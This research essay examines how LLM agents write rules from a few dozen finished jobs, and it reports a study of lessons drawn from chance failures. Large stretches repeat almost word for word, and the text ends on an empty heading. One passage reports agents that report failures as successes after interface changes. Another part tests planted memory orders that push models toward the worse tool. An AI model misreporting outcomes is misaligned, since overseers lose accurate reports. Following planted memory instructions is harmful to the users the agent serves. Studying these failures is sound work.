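# How AI agents draw false rules from small samples of their own work

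## How agents turn finished jobs into rules, and what a few dozen jobs can show

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in steps. It opens a web page or runs a command, reads the result, and picks the next step. By default, the model keeps nothing from one task to the next. Since 2023, several research groups have tried to change that without retraining the model. In their approach, the agent writes short rules based on its finished work and adds them to the instructions it reads before starting new work.

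Turning finished jobs into rules takes few resources, and people can read the rules and dispute them. But an agent may have only a few dozen finished jobs to learn from, and in a record that short, luck alone produces patterns that look convincing. Once a rule is stored, it also influences the agent's later work, which can keep that work from showing that the rule is false.

### One turn of the loop

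A job, which benchmarks usually call a task, is one piece of work that an agent carries out from start to finish. The agent leaves behind a trajectory, the record of its steps, tool calls and results. A test suite or a customer can then give a verdict on whether the job succeeded. Often nobody does, and the system falls back on a self-grade, a verdict that the agent or a related model gives without seeing the true answer. From the trajectory and the verdict, a model writes a lesson, a rule in words such as "open the full order history before naming the first purchase", and saves it in a memory bank. When the next job arrives, the system searches the bank and pastes whatever looks relevant into the agent's prompt. The new trajectory then goes through the same process.

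Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey, writes the loop as two formulas:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

In the first, the agent's policy π (the model plus its prompt) chooses an action a at step t from the current input x, the goal g, and whatever the reading operation R retrieves from the memory M. In the second, an updating operation U builds the next memory from the old one, the input, the action, the feedback o from the environment and any reward signal r. What the agent writes down therefore depends on its actions, which depended on what it had written down earlier.

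Neither formula includes a step that checks whether M is true. Designers can add one to U, but few seem to. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) lists validation as a separate stage between writing and organising, and calls it "the missing gate". In the 435 works coded for the paper, research focuses more on accumulating and retrieving stored material than on governing it. One of the paper's examples is a skill that an agent distils from a single successful run and then reuses in a situation the skill no longer fits.

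### From second attempts to a memory bank

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that uses each lesson to retry the task that produced it. An actor does the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model reads the failed trajectory and writes down what to do differently. The agent then tries again with that note in its prompt. On ALFWorld, a set of 134 household tasks played through in text, such as chilling a tomato in the fridge, the agent completed 130 over repeated trials. The evaluator behind that figure was a crude rule that made the agent reflect and restart after more than three cycles of the same action and the same response, or after 30 actions. The memory usually held only one to three notes, so a bad note did limited harm. Shinn and colleagues acknowledged that the method has no formal guarantee of success.

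Agents began to carry lessons from one task to another with *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023). The agent first collects trajectories on a set of training tasks, retrying the ones it fails. A model then reads either a failed and a successful attempt at the same task, or a batch of successes from different tasks, and adds, rewrites, upvotes or downvotes rules in a running list. A new rule starts with a count of two and is removed at zero. Zhao and colleagues added the counts because even a successful trajectory can mislead. But they prompt the model to upvote a rule that is strongly relevant to the task and to downvote one that contradicts or duplicates another rule, so the counts don't show whether jobs went better with a rule than without it.

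*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) showed that an agent could learn as it worked through a stream of jobs, without a separate training stage. A language model judges each finished run. If the run passes, a model turns it into a workflow, which is a routine with general slots in place of particulars, so "dry cat food" becomes a slot for any product name. On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on five websites, the agent completed 35.5% of the tasks, compared with 23.5% for the best earlier method that used no human knowledge of the sites.

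Wang and colleagues also claim fast learning "from a small amount of data, i.e., about 40 queries", and show a curve for the map tasks. Each task is new to the agent when it arrives, so the running score is a reasonable test of the memory as a whole. But it doesn't test any single workflow, and a success rate over 40 tasks has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. A separate run on roughly 200 tasks provides better evidence. WebArena makes many of its tasks from shared templates, so an agent can solve one task by almost copying a routine from another with the same template. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues kept only one task per template in the separate run. Their agent scored 33.2%, and the best of the other autonomous agents scored 23.2%.

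Like the first two systems, and unlike Agent Workflow Memory, *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses failures as well as successes. It gives the model different writing instructions depending on how the run was judged. After a success, the model has to analyse why the run worked and summarise strategies that would transfer. After a failure, it has to reflect on the causes and write preventive advice. In both cases it may write at most three items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the content. The system adds them to the bank without pruning anything. For the next job, it scores how similar the new request is to each old one and by default retrieves the items from the closest match. On WebArena's shopping tasks, success fell from 49.7% with one retrieved job to 44.4% with four.

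The instruction for failures is written as if every failed run contains a cause worth writing about. A model that is told a run failed and asked for the lesson will probably produce one, whether the trouble was a poor plan or a slow server. The verdict of failure may also be wrong. The judge in ReasoningBank is the same model as the agent, and on the shopping tasks its verdicts matched the true ones 72.7% of the time, which would mean about eight wrong verdicts in a stream of 30 jobs. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different quality and found similar success rates with judges that were 70% to 90% accurate. This suggests that errors in that range have little effect on the average score, but it doesn't show how many of the individual lessons were true.

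Overall, ReasoningBank raised success on 684 WebArena tasks by between 4.6 and 8.3 points, depending on the model. The case for learning from failures rests on a smaller gain, from 46.5% to 49.7% on the 187 shopping tasks when failures were added, which is six tasks. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an agent with no memory three times over WebArena, and its best and worst runs on the shopping tasks differed by 3.7 points, or seven tasks. On 180 tasks in GitLab, a site for managing code, the gap was 4.4 points. Their agent used a different model, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that two identical runs can differ by about six tasks.

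### Thirty jobs and twenty features

An agent at work has far fewer results to learn from than a benchmark with hundreds of tasks. Suppose it has finished 30 jobs and 18 succeeded, a success rate of 60%. The standard error of a rate p over n independent jobs is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which here is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4/30, or about 0.089. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin, about 17.5 points either way, so the agent's underlying rate could plausibly be as low as 43% or as high as 77%. This margin reflects sampling error. Halving the margin takes four times as many jobs, and reducing it to five points takes about 370 jobs in total.

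Besides its overall success rate, an agent that writes lessons looks for differences between the jobs that worked and the jobs that didn't. Suppose a yes/no feature with no bearing on success, such as whether the request mentioned a date, splits the 30 jobs at random into two groups of 15. How often will one group have at least 12 successes (80%) and the other at most 6 (40%)?

The answer comes from counting, using what statisticians call the hypergeometric distribution. There are 155,117,520 ways to choose 15 jobs out of 30. In 4,687,104 of them, or 3.02%, the group with the feature gets at least 12 of the 18 successes. The group without the feature is just as likely to get at least 12, so a gap at least this wide appears about 6% of the time even when the feature is irrelevant.

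Six percent sounds tolerable, and for one feature named in advance it might be. But a job has many features. If k of them are irrelevant and independent of one another, the chance that at least one shows the gap is 1 − (1 − 0.0604)ᵏ:

| Irrelevant features | Chance that at least one shows 80% against 40% or wider |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 5 | 27% |
| 10 | 46% |
| 20 | 71% |
| 40 | 92% |

With 20 features, an agent has a 71% chance of finding a striking pattern by chance alone. The more features it checks, the less a striking pattern in any one of them means, which is known as the problem of multiple comparisons. Real features overlap (long jobs also tend to involve more tools), which somewhat lowers the effective number, but a trajectory holds far more than 20 details.

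A statistician who knew there were 20 candidate features could correct for that number by requiring a wider gap. To keep the chance of any false alarm under 5%, the gap would have to be 14 successes out of 15 against 4 out of 15, or 93% against 27%. Thirteen against five would not be enough, because at least one of 20 useless features shows a gap that large about 14% of the time. Few true rules about office work or web browsing are that strong, and I suspect there are fewer of them than there are rules that agents write down.

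## How agents turn finished jobs into rules, and what a few dozen jobs can show

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in steps. It opens a web page or runs a command, reads what comes back, and picks the next step. By default the model keeps nothing from one task to the next. Since 2023 several research groups have tried to change that without retraining the model. Their agents write short rules based on finished tasks, and these rules are added to the model's instructions for later tasks.

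The method takes few resources, and people can read and dispute the rules. Its weakness is the small amount of evidence behind each rule. An agent may have only a few dozen finished tasks to learn from, and in a record that short, luck alone produces patterns that look convincing. Once stored, a rule also influences the later work that might have shown it to be false.

### One turn of the loop

A job is one piece of work that an agent carries out from start to finish, which benchmarks usually call a task. The trajectory is the record of the agent's steps, tool calls and results. A test suite or a customer can judge whether the job succeeded. Often neither does, and the system relies on a self-grade, a verdict that the agent or a related model gives without seeing the true answer. A model uses the trajectory and the verdict to write a lesson, a rule in words such as "open the full order history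 before naming the first purchase", and saves it in a memory bank. When the next job arrives, the system searches the bank for lessons that look relevant and adds them to the agent's prompt. The new trajectory then goes through the same process.

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey, writes the loop as two formulas:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

The agent's policy π (the model plus its prompt) chooses an action a at step t from the current input x, the goal g, and whatever the reading operation R retrieves from the memory M. An updating operation U then builds the next memory from the old one, the input, the action, the feedback o from the environment, and any reward signal r. So what the agent writes down depends on actions that were themselves influenced by what it had written down earlier.

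Neither formula contains a step that checks whether M is true. A designer can add one inside U, but few seem to. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, list validation as a separate stage between writing and organising, and call it "the missing gate". In the 435 works they coded, research focuses more on accumulating and retrieving stored material than on governing it. One of their examples is a skill that an agent distils from a single successful run and then replays in a situation it no longer fits.

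### From second attempts to a memory bank

In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had an agent apply each lesson to the same task that produced it. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model reads the failed trajectory and writes down what to do differently. The agent then retries the task with that note in its prompt. On ALFWorld, the agent completed 130 of 134 text-based household tasks, such as chilling a tomato in the fridge, over repeated trials. For that result, the evaluator was a crude rule that made the agent reflect and restart if it repeated the same action and got the same response for more than three cycles, or if it took more than 30 actions. The memory usually held only one to three notes, which limited the harm a bad note could do. Shinn and colleagues acknowledged that the method has no formal guarantee of success.

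In *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023), an agent carries lessons from one task to another. It first collects trajectories on a set of training tasks, retrying the ones it fails. A model then reads either a failed and a successful attempt at the same task, or a batch of successes from different tasks, and edits a running list of rules. It can add a rule, rewrite one, vote one up or vote one down. A new rule starts with a count of two and is deleted when its count reaches zero. Zhao and colleagues added the counts because even a successful trajectory can mislead. But the model's instructions are to upvote a rule that is strongly relevant to the task and downvote one that contradicts or duplicates another rule, so the votes don't measure whether jobs went better with the rule than without it.

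Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*, showed that an agent could learn from its jobs as it did them, without a separate training stage. A language model judges each finished run. If the run passes, a model turns it into a workflow, a general routine that replaces details such as "dry cat food" with a slot for any product name. On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on five websites, the agent completed 35.5% of the tasks, compared with 23.5% for the best earlier method that used no human knowledge of the sites.

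Wang and colleagues also claim fast learning from "about 40 queries", and show a curve for the map tasks. Each task in the stream is new to the agent when it arrives, so the running score is a reasonable test of the memory as a whole. But it doesn't test any single workflow, and a success rate over 40 tasks has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. A separate run on roughly 200 tasks is better evidence. WebArena makes many of its tasks from shared templates, so a routine from one task can solve others from the same template almost by copying. For this run, they kept only one task per template. The agent scored 33.2%, and the best of the other autonomous agents scored 23.2%.

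*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) learns from failures as well as successes, as Reflexion and ExpeL did, whereas Agent Workflow Memory discarded failures. After a run judged successful, the model has to analyse why it worked and summarise strategies that would transfer. After a run judged a failure, it has to reflect on the causes and write preventive advice. In both cases it may write at most three items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the content. The system adds them to the bank without pruning anything. For the next job, it compares the new request with all the old ones by a numerical measure of similarity, and by default retrieves the items from the single closest match. On WebArena's shopping tasks, the success rate fell from 49.7% with one retrieved job to 44.4% with four.

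The instruction for failures asks for a lesson even when the run contains no cause worth writing about. The model will probably produce one, whether the trouble was a poor plan or a slow server. The verdict of failure may also be wrong. In ReasoningBank, the same model serves as agent and judge, and its verdicts on the shopping tasks were correct 72.7% of the time, which would mean about eight wrong verdicts in a stream of 30 jobs. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different quality and found that the agent's success rate was similar anywhere between 70% and 90% judge accuracy. This suggests that errors in that range have little effect on the average score, but it doesn't show how many of the individual lessons were true.

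ReasoningBank raised success on 684 WebArena tasks by between 4.6 and 8.3 points, depending on the model. The evidence for learning from failures comes from the 187 shopping tasks, where adding failures to the memory raised success from 46.5% to 49.7%, a gain of six tasks. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an agent with no memory over WebArena three times. Its best and worst runs differed by 3.7 points, or seven tasks, on the shopping tasks, and by 4.4 points on 180 tasks in GitLab, a site for managing code. Their agent used a different model, so the comparison is loose, but a gain of six tasks is about as large as the difference that can occur between two identical runs.

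### Thirty jobs and twenty features

An agent at work usually has far fewer results to learn from than a benchmark with hundreds of tasks provides. Suppose it has finished 30 jobs and 18 succeeded, a success rate of 60%. The standard error of a rate p over n independent jobs is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which here is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4/30, or about 0.089. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin, about 17.5 points either way, so the agent's underlying rate could plausibly be 43% or 77%. This sampling error shrinks slowly as jobs accumulate. Halving the margin takes four times as many jobs, and reducing it to five points takes about 370 in total.

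To write lessons, an agent needs to know not only its overall success rate but also what separates the jobs that worked from the jobs that didn't. Suppose a yes/no feature, such as whether the request mentioned a date, has no bearing on success and splits the 30 jobs at random into two groups of 15. How often will one group have at least 12 successes (80%) and the other at most 6 (40%)?

The probability can be calculated by counting, using the hypergeometric distribution. There are 155,117,520 ways to choose 15 jobs out of 30. In 4,687,104 of them, or 3.02%, the group with the feature gets at least 12 of the 18 successes. The group without it is just as likely to get that many, so an irrelevant feature produces a gap this wide about 6% of the time.

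Six percent sounds tolerable, and for a single feature chosen in advance it might be. But a job has many features. If k of them are irrelevant and independent of one another, the chance that at least one shows the gap is 1 − (1 − 0.0604)ᵏ:

| Irrelevant features | Chance that at least one shows 80% against 40%, or wider |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 5 | 27% |
| 10 | 46% |
| 20 | 71% |
| 40 | 92% |

With 20 features, none of which matters, an agent still has a 71% chance of finding a striking pattern. This is the problem of multiple comparisons. A striking pattern in one feature is weaker evidence when the agent has checked many others. Real features overlap (long jobs also tend to involve more tools), which lowers the effective number somewhat, but a trajectory holds far more than 20 details.

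A statistician who knew there were 20 candidates could correct for this by requiring a wider gap. To keep the chance of any false alarm under 5%, the gap would have to be 14 successes out of 15 against 4 out of 15, or 93% against 27%. Thirteen against five would be too small, because at least one of 20 useless features would show a gap that large about 14% of the time. Few true rules about web browsing or office work are likely to be that strong. The agent can't make this correction anyway, because it never lists its candidates. It reads the trajectories and writes about whatever stands out, and nobody records how many other features it could have picked.

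Du describes a proposed safeguard that requires the agent to cite evidence for each lesson, such as three concrete failures to support "API X is unreliable" (an API lets one program call another). Du adds that the evidence may itself be unrepresentative. In the 30-job example, 12 jobs failed, and a useless feature is present in six of those on average. More than 99% of useless features are present in at least three. The safeguard would stop a lesson with no basis, but nearly any chance pattern could meet it.

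Agents also lose information when they put a pattern into words. The written lesson usually leaves out the sample size, which a count such as "twelve of fifteen against six of fifteen" would show. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) reports a manual inspection that traced lessons from the failed trajectory to the stored text. One of its four kinds of error is distortion, in which an observation loses its conditions or becomes more certain when it is stored. For example, "search timed out on two long queries" would become "avoid search".

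*Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026) finds that harmful false lessons came from families of rules that sound useful. On AppWorld, a benchmark of jobs in simulated everyday apps, these lessons told the agent to submit an answer at the end even when the job called for none, and the agent then failed the answer check more often. The model that wrote the lessons had seen only whether jobs passed or failed, not how they were checked, so it guessed wrongly what the checker required. When it could see which tests had failed, it wrote no harmful lessons of this kind.

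### Why a useless lesson can seem to work

An extreme result is usually due partly to luck, and luck doesn't carry over, so the next result tends to be less extreme. This is called regression to the mean. In the 30-job example, the jobs with the irrelevant feature succeeded 12 times out of 15, but the expected number of successes in the next 15 such jobs is nine.

Regression to the mean makes a lesson drawn from a lucky streak look worse than it is, and one drawn from an unlucky streak look better. Preventive advice benefits from this because agents write it after things have gone badly. An agent with a true success rate of 60% will get three or fewer successes in a given ten jobs about 5% of the time. If it then writes a lesson that has no effect, the expected number of successes in the next ten jobs is still six, at least double the previous count.

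Retrying a failed job can mislead in the same way, because some failures were bad luck and a second attempt alone would have fixed them. The only way to know is to run second attempts without the lesson, as Shinn and colleagues did. On ALFWorld, the agent without reflections also kept solving more tasks until it levelled off between the sixth and seventh trials, so part of the apparent learning there came from retrying alone. On HotPotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the agents without reflections never solved a question on a later trial that they had failed on the first, so retrying alone can't explain the gains from reflection in that experiment.

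### When the rule supplies its own evidence

An agent can mistake noise for signal when it writes a rule. Self-confirmation is a separate error that happens later, when the agent judges the rule using evidence that the rule has influenced, either directly or through how the evidence was graded.

Du's example is an agent that wrongly concludes "API X always returns errors with parameter Y". The agent stops making that call, so it never sees the call succeed and keeps the false lesson for as long as it runs. Self-grading can go wrong in a similar way if the agent counts following the lesson as a sign that the job went well.

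A useless lesson can also gain false support, less noticeably, when the agent simply follows it. If the agent does so for the next 30 jobs and its true success rate stays at 60%, about 18 will succeed, all with the lesson in the prompt. The record will seem to confirm the lesson 18 times. There are no jobs without the lesson for comparison, but any system that counts successes in the lesson's favour will rate it higher as successes accumulate.

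Either fault can occur without the other. "Jobs that arrive on a Tuesday go well" is probably noise, but an agent that takes jobs as they come will keep getting them on Tuesdays and Thursdays, so it will eventually disprove the rule if it counts the results accurately. The lesson about API X may have begun as a sound observation, made in a week when the service was down, but more data won't correct it because the agent has stopped collecting the kind it needs.

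Asking a model which of its lessons are helping doesn't give reliable answers. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* reports that the model's tags on harmful lessons were mostly "helpful" for a 27-billion-parameter model and for a model from Google's Gemma family. For a 9-billion-parameter model, the tags were mostly right. Someone who had only the tags could not tell whether to trust them.

### Jobs kept back for the test

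The usual remedy is to test the lesson on a held-out set, which consists of jobs set aside for measuring that the agent used neither to write the lesson nor to choose it. The original 30 jobs can't test the lesson because the agent wrote it to fit them, so it would pass whether or not it holds for other jobs.

Testing a rule on new jobs makes a false pattern much less likely to survive. In the original jobs, any of 20 features could produce the gap, in either direction, so there was a 71% chance of finding at least one such pattern. The new jobs test only one feature in one direction. If there are 30 of them, again split 15 and 15 with 18 successes, a useless feature will show a gap that large again in the same direction about 3% of the time.

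If a lesson tells the agent what to do, the test also needs jobs done without the lesson, preferably with the lesson assigned to jobs at random. Someone or something other than the agent has to judge the results, or the problem of self-confirmation returns. Reusing the test set also makes it less reliable. If a developer tries 20 lessons on it and keeps the best, that lesson's score is biased upward because the same set was used to select it (the winner's curse).

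ExpeL, an agent that Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2023, writes rules from training tasks and then gets one try at each unseen task. They scored the rules and retrieved examples together, so the agent could do well even if some of its rules were useless.

Even a clean test can include too few jobs. Detecting a true improvement in success rate from 60% to 70% four times out of five takes about 350 jobs with the lesson and 350 without. A test on thirty held-out jobs can show that a lesson is badly wrong, but it will usually miss a modest improvement.

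*From Agent Failures to Text Policies* (2026) reports that none of the methods it tried produced a reliable gain in held-out tests. Rules that a model learned from step-by-step traces beat rules from compact summaries by 3.75 points, but still left the agent 1.88 points below one with a fixed prompt. GEPA, which searches through many rounds of prompt revisions, scored 20.00% after 642 practice runs, against 18.75% for the fixed prompt. A manual audit of 32 of the rules helps explain the results. Seven were grounded strategies an agent could carry out, nine were plausible but too generic, and sixteen were shortcuts, wrong in meaning or malformed.

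## A lesson written from one chance failure

A good choice can fail through bad luck. If an agent picks a tool that works 84% of the time, about one job in six will still fail, and an agent that writes a lesson after every failure will write one after these too. A single unlucky job can therefore produce a false rule, even without a misleading pattern across 30 jobs.

### Outcome bias in people

People make a similar mistake, called outcome bias, when they judge a decision by its result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to rate the thinking behind medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life, but that kills 8% of patients. The students gave the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died,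 although the physician had the same information in both versions. Most of the students questioned afterwards said that outcomes shouldn't count, but their ratings showed the bias anyway.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. On average, people rated the decision 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Even among the 44 people who said that outcomes shouldn't count, the gap was 0.75 points.

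An outcome is sometimes real evidence, and Baron and Hershey use decks of cards to explain when. A person learns a little about a deck of unknown make-up from each card they draw, but learns nothing about an ordinary pack by drawing a card and putting it back. In their last experiment, 111 students read about a classmate who drew from both kinds of deck and either won twice or lost twice. When the classmate began with the unknown deck, the one who lost had made the better decisions, because a losing card was a reason to change decks and a winning card was a reason to stay. The students still became more willing to let the classmate choose for them after wins, and less willing after losses.

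### Two tools and one earlier run

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether one chance outcome can affect a later choice through a lesson written by a language model. In each of the study's 256 invented settings, or "worlds", either of two tools can do a routine job, such as exporting sales records or sending invoices, at the same cost. A log gives the results of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool succeeded in 80% to 93% of its runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%.

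In one sample world, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs (84%) and the worse one in 145 of 240 (60%). Another failure would leave the better tool at 202 of 241, still 84%, because one more result barely changes a success rate based on so many runs. Nakayashiki kept only worlds in which the better tool would stay at least 10 percentage points ahead even if it failed once more and the other tool succeeded once more.

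Each world came with four scripted versions of an earlier run. The agent had called either the better or the worse tool, and the run had either succeeded or hit a passing error, such as a server that was temporarily unavailable. A model wrote a lesson from that run, using the instructions in ReasoningBank's released code with two small changes of wording. A fresh session of the same model then read the log, the result of the earlier run and one memory item, and named the tool it would call first in the next run. The memory item was one of these:

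- a matched lesson, written from the run whose result the reader had just seen
- a swapped lesson, written from the version of that run with the opposite outcome
- a true but irrelevant fact about the job
- a planted order to use the worse tool every time, with no reason given

Nakayashiki compared three sets of writing instructions, so the eight memory items included three matched and three swapped lessons. Eight items, four earlier runs, 256 worlds and 11 models make 90,112 combinations, and 90,084 of them produced a usable answer. Nakayashiki published the code, the worlds and the planned analysis with a timestamp before the main run began, so the main result can't be a pattern picked out afterwards.

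### Measuring what the lesson added

A reader might avoid a tool that has just failed, whatever is in its memory. To separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of the failure, Nakayashiki used a difference-in-differences. Let Y[o, m] be the share of readers who chose the worse tool after outcome o (f for failure, s for success) with memory item m. For earlier runs in which the agent had called the better tool, the measure is

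P2 = (Y[f, matched lesson] − Y[s, matched lesson]) − (Y[f, irrelevant fact] − Y[s, irrelevant fact])

The first bracket is the change in wrong choices between a success and a failure when the reader has the matching lesson. The second is the same change when the reader has an irrelevant fact. If readers reacted only to the failure, the brackets would be equal and P2 would be zero.

Averaged over the 11 models, readers chose the worse tool this often:

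| Memory item | Better tool had just failed | Better tool had just succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson written from the failure | 11.6% | 0.2% |
| Lesson written from the success | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Irrelevant fact | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Planted order | 17.6% | 15.0% |

P2 is therefore (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1), or 11.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 9.7 to 12.6. In the sample world, each wrong choice lowers the chance of success by about 24 points, so this effect would cause nearly three extra failures in every hundred runs that follow a chance failure. That is a modest increase from reading one lesson once, but agents may read a lesson in a memory bank many times.

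The effect needed both the failure and the lesson. Readers who saw the failure with an irrelevant fact almost always kept to the better tool, and so did readers who saw the lesson written from the failure after a success. The effect could therefore come from the lesson's advice or from a second mention of the failure. Nakayashiki proposes a follow-up to separate these, using a memory item that records the failure but gives no advice.

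### Why a matched lesson adds no evidence

The model that wrote the lesson had seen the log, the agent's choice and the result. The reader had all of that too. Write θ for the true reliability of the two tools, D for the record that writer and reader share, and L for the lesson. The lesson depends on θ only through D, so

P(θ | D, L) = P(θ | D)

Once the reader has the record, the lesson gives it no reason to change its estimate of either tool. The writer was the same model, so it had no expertise that the reader lacked.

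This argument assumes that the reader knows where the lesson came from. The prompt said only that the memory items came from earlier runs of the task, so a reader could have thought the lesson summarized long experience. Nakayashiki acknowledges this and treats the zero as a benchmark for an ideal reader.

Switching tools after a failure can still be reasonable if the failure may come from a continuing fault. Suppose that, after seeing the failure, the reader thinks there is a probability q that the better tool is now broken and will fail again. In the sample world, that tool's chance of success on the next run is then (1 − q) × 84%, and the other tool is more likely to succeed once q is above about 28%.

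In half of the worlds, the log included a note that there had been no outages and that failures were independent one-off events. In those worlds, q is zero and switching is clearly a mistake. In the other half, the log gave only the counts, so the reader had to judge q for itself. P2 was 4.2 points in the first half and 18.1 in the second, so most of the overall effect comes from worlds where switching is defensible. Even there, the lesson gave the reader no new information about q. Readers given an irrelevant fact faced the same doubt but chose the worse tool in fewer than 1% of cases. The two halves contain different worlds, and Nakayashiki planned the comparison only as a description, so it doesn't prove that adding the note about outages to a log would protect an agent.

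In some settings a recent failure deserves more weight than a long record. *Experience Rot* (2026) tests agents on small artificial services whose interfaces change without notice. After earlier successes, the agents stop checking their results. When the interface changes, they report failures as successes, and if the documentation is incomplete, they do worse than agents with no experience. An agent in that setting would be wrong to dismiss a failure as bad luck. Checking the stored result caught the change reliably, while version labels and pointers to the documentation did not, but it took extra model calls. The readers in Nakayashiki's worlds could not run such a check.

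### Some models carried the chance and others didn't

Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in any of the conditions that P2 compares. P2 was largest for Qwen 3.8 Max, at 35.2 points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 27.7. It was between 10.5 and 16.6 for Mistral Large 4, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7. The estimates for Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna were 4.7 and 3.1, and the registered test didn't confirm an effect for either. Nakayashiki treats the results for single models as exploratory. Each model read only its own lessons, so it isn't clear whether Qwen 3.8 Max writes worse lessons or follows them more readily.

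The stored lessons suggest that a reader can misapply a good lesson and that a lesson can also be bad in itself. After a failed backup, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that an agent should try the other backup tool in the same run if the first one fails. That is good advice for a run in progress, but the next reader applied it at the start of a new run, before anything had failed, and called the worse tool first. According to the log in that world, failures were independent, and the reader even mentioned this in its reason. In another world, Grok 4.7 wrote a bad lesson, which described a tool's historical success rate as "a weak tie-break" although the log covered 180 runs of each tool.

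In one world, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and advised keeping the more reliable tool. Nakayashiki chose the examples by fixed rules and didn't measure how common each kind of lesson was.

Two simple screens for the problem would not have worked. One is to look for lessons that name the worse tool. About 67% of the lessons Claude Opus 5.5 wrote after a failure named it, but the lessons had no effect on the reader. Grok 4.7's lessons did have an effect, though none named it. The other screen is to plant a bad instruction and see whether the model obeys. Kimi K3 never obeyed it in 1,024 answers, and Grok 4.7 chose the worse tool only four times, yet lessons from chance failures affected both models.

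Lucky successes had almost no effect. When the worse tool had happened to work for the agent, readers with the matching lesson chose that tool in 0.4% of cases, compared with 0.3% with an irrelevant fact. The difference-in-differences was 0.2 points, and its interval included zero. One likely reason is that the log contradicts any lesson in favour of the worse tool. An agent without a log might well repeat a lucky choice, but Nakayashiki didn't test readers without one. The scripts also differed, because the agent gave a reason for calling the better tool but not the worse one.

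### Two changes to the writing instructions

ReasoningBank prompts for a cause after every failure. Nakayashiki suspects that this encourages changing the plan even when it was sound, and has tested two alternatives.

The first adds a three-sentence note with instructions for the writer to judge the decision by what the agent knew at the time and to give different advice only if the decision was unsound. The note also has a reminder that a single outcome doesn't settle whether the decision was right. Baron and Hershey similarly suggested that people go back over a bad result from the decision-maker's point of view. With the note, the rate of wrong choices after a chance failure fell from 11.6% to 7.5%.

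The second alternative uses the same instruction after successes and failures, and tells the writer to say so if nothing about the task needs to change. The rate fell to 3.1%. For the six models with a confirmed effect, the rates were:

| Model | Original instructions | Added note | Single instruction | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
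| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |

The added note failed the registered test of improvement for Qwen 3.8 Max, Mistral Large 4 and Kimi K3. The single instruction failed it only for Mistral Large 4. In one Mistral Large 4 world, the writer had the note but still advised switching tools immediately after a lock timeout, and the reader did so at the start of the next run. The single instruction changes two things at once, so the improvement could come from the neutral wording, the option to change nothing, or both.

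Every failure in the study was temporary, so the results don't show what either change would do when a tool stays broken. A writer that is slower to blame the tool may also be slower to notice a real fault, such as the silent interface changes in *Experience Rot*. Anyone who adopts the single instruction should test it on both temporary and lasting failures.

Another approach is to make lessons more cautious. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) gives a prompt for writing failure lessons in conditional form, each with a cue for when it applies and a confidence rating. The prompt also includes a rule against claiming that one episode proves future effectiveness. This should help with lessons like Grok 4.7's, a general rule based on one eviction by a job scheduler. It would do less for the backup example, because that lesson was already conditional and the reader applied it where the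 condition didn't hold.

### What the experiment leaves out

Nakayashiki studied one lesson that a model read once. The readers only named a tool and didn't run it, so no second result could correct or strengthen the lesson. In a working memory bank, an agent might retrieve several lessons that disagree or repeat the same mistake. The readers could also see the full log, which should have made a bad lesson easier to resist. The worlds were invented, so the 11.6% isn't an estimate of how often deployed agents go wrong.

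Nakayashiki used Claude Opus 5.5 for most of the design, the code and the drafting. That model was also one of the 11 tested, and it had one of the three perfect scores. Scoring was a mechanical count of tool names, and the records are public, which limits the room for bias. Language models reviewed the study and independently recalculated the results, and no outside human reviewer had assessed it when it appeared.

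### Guards against failures that never happened

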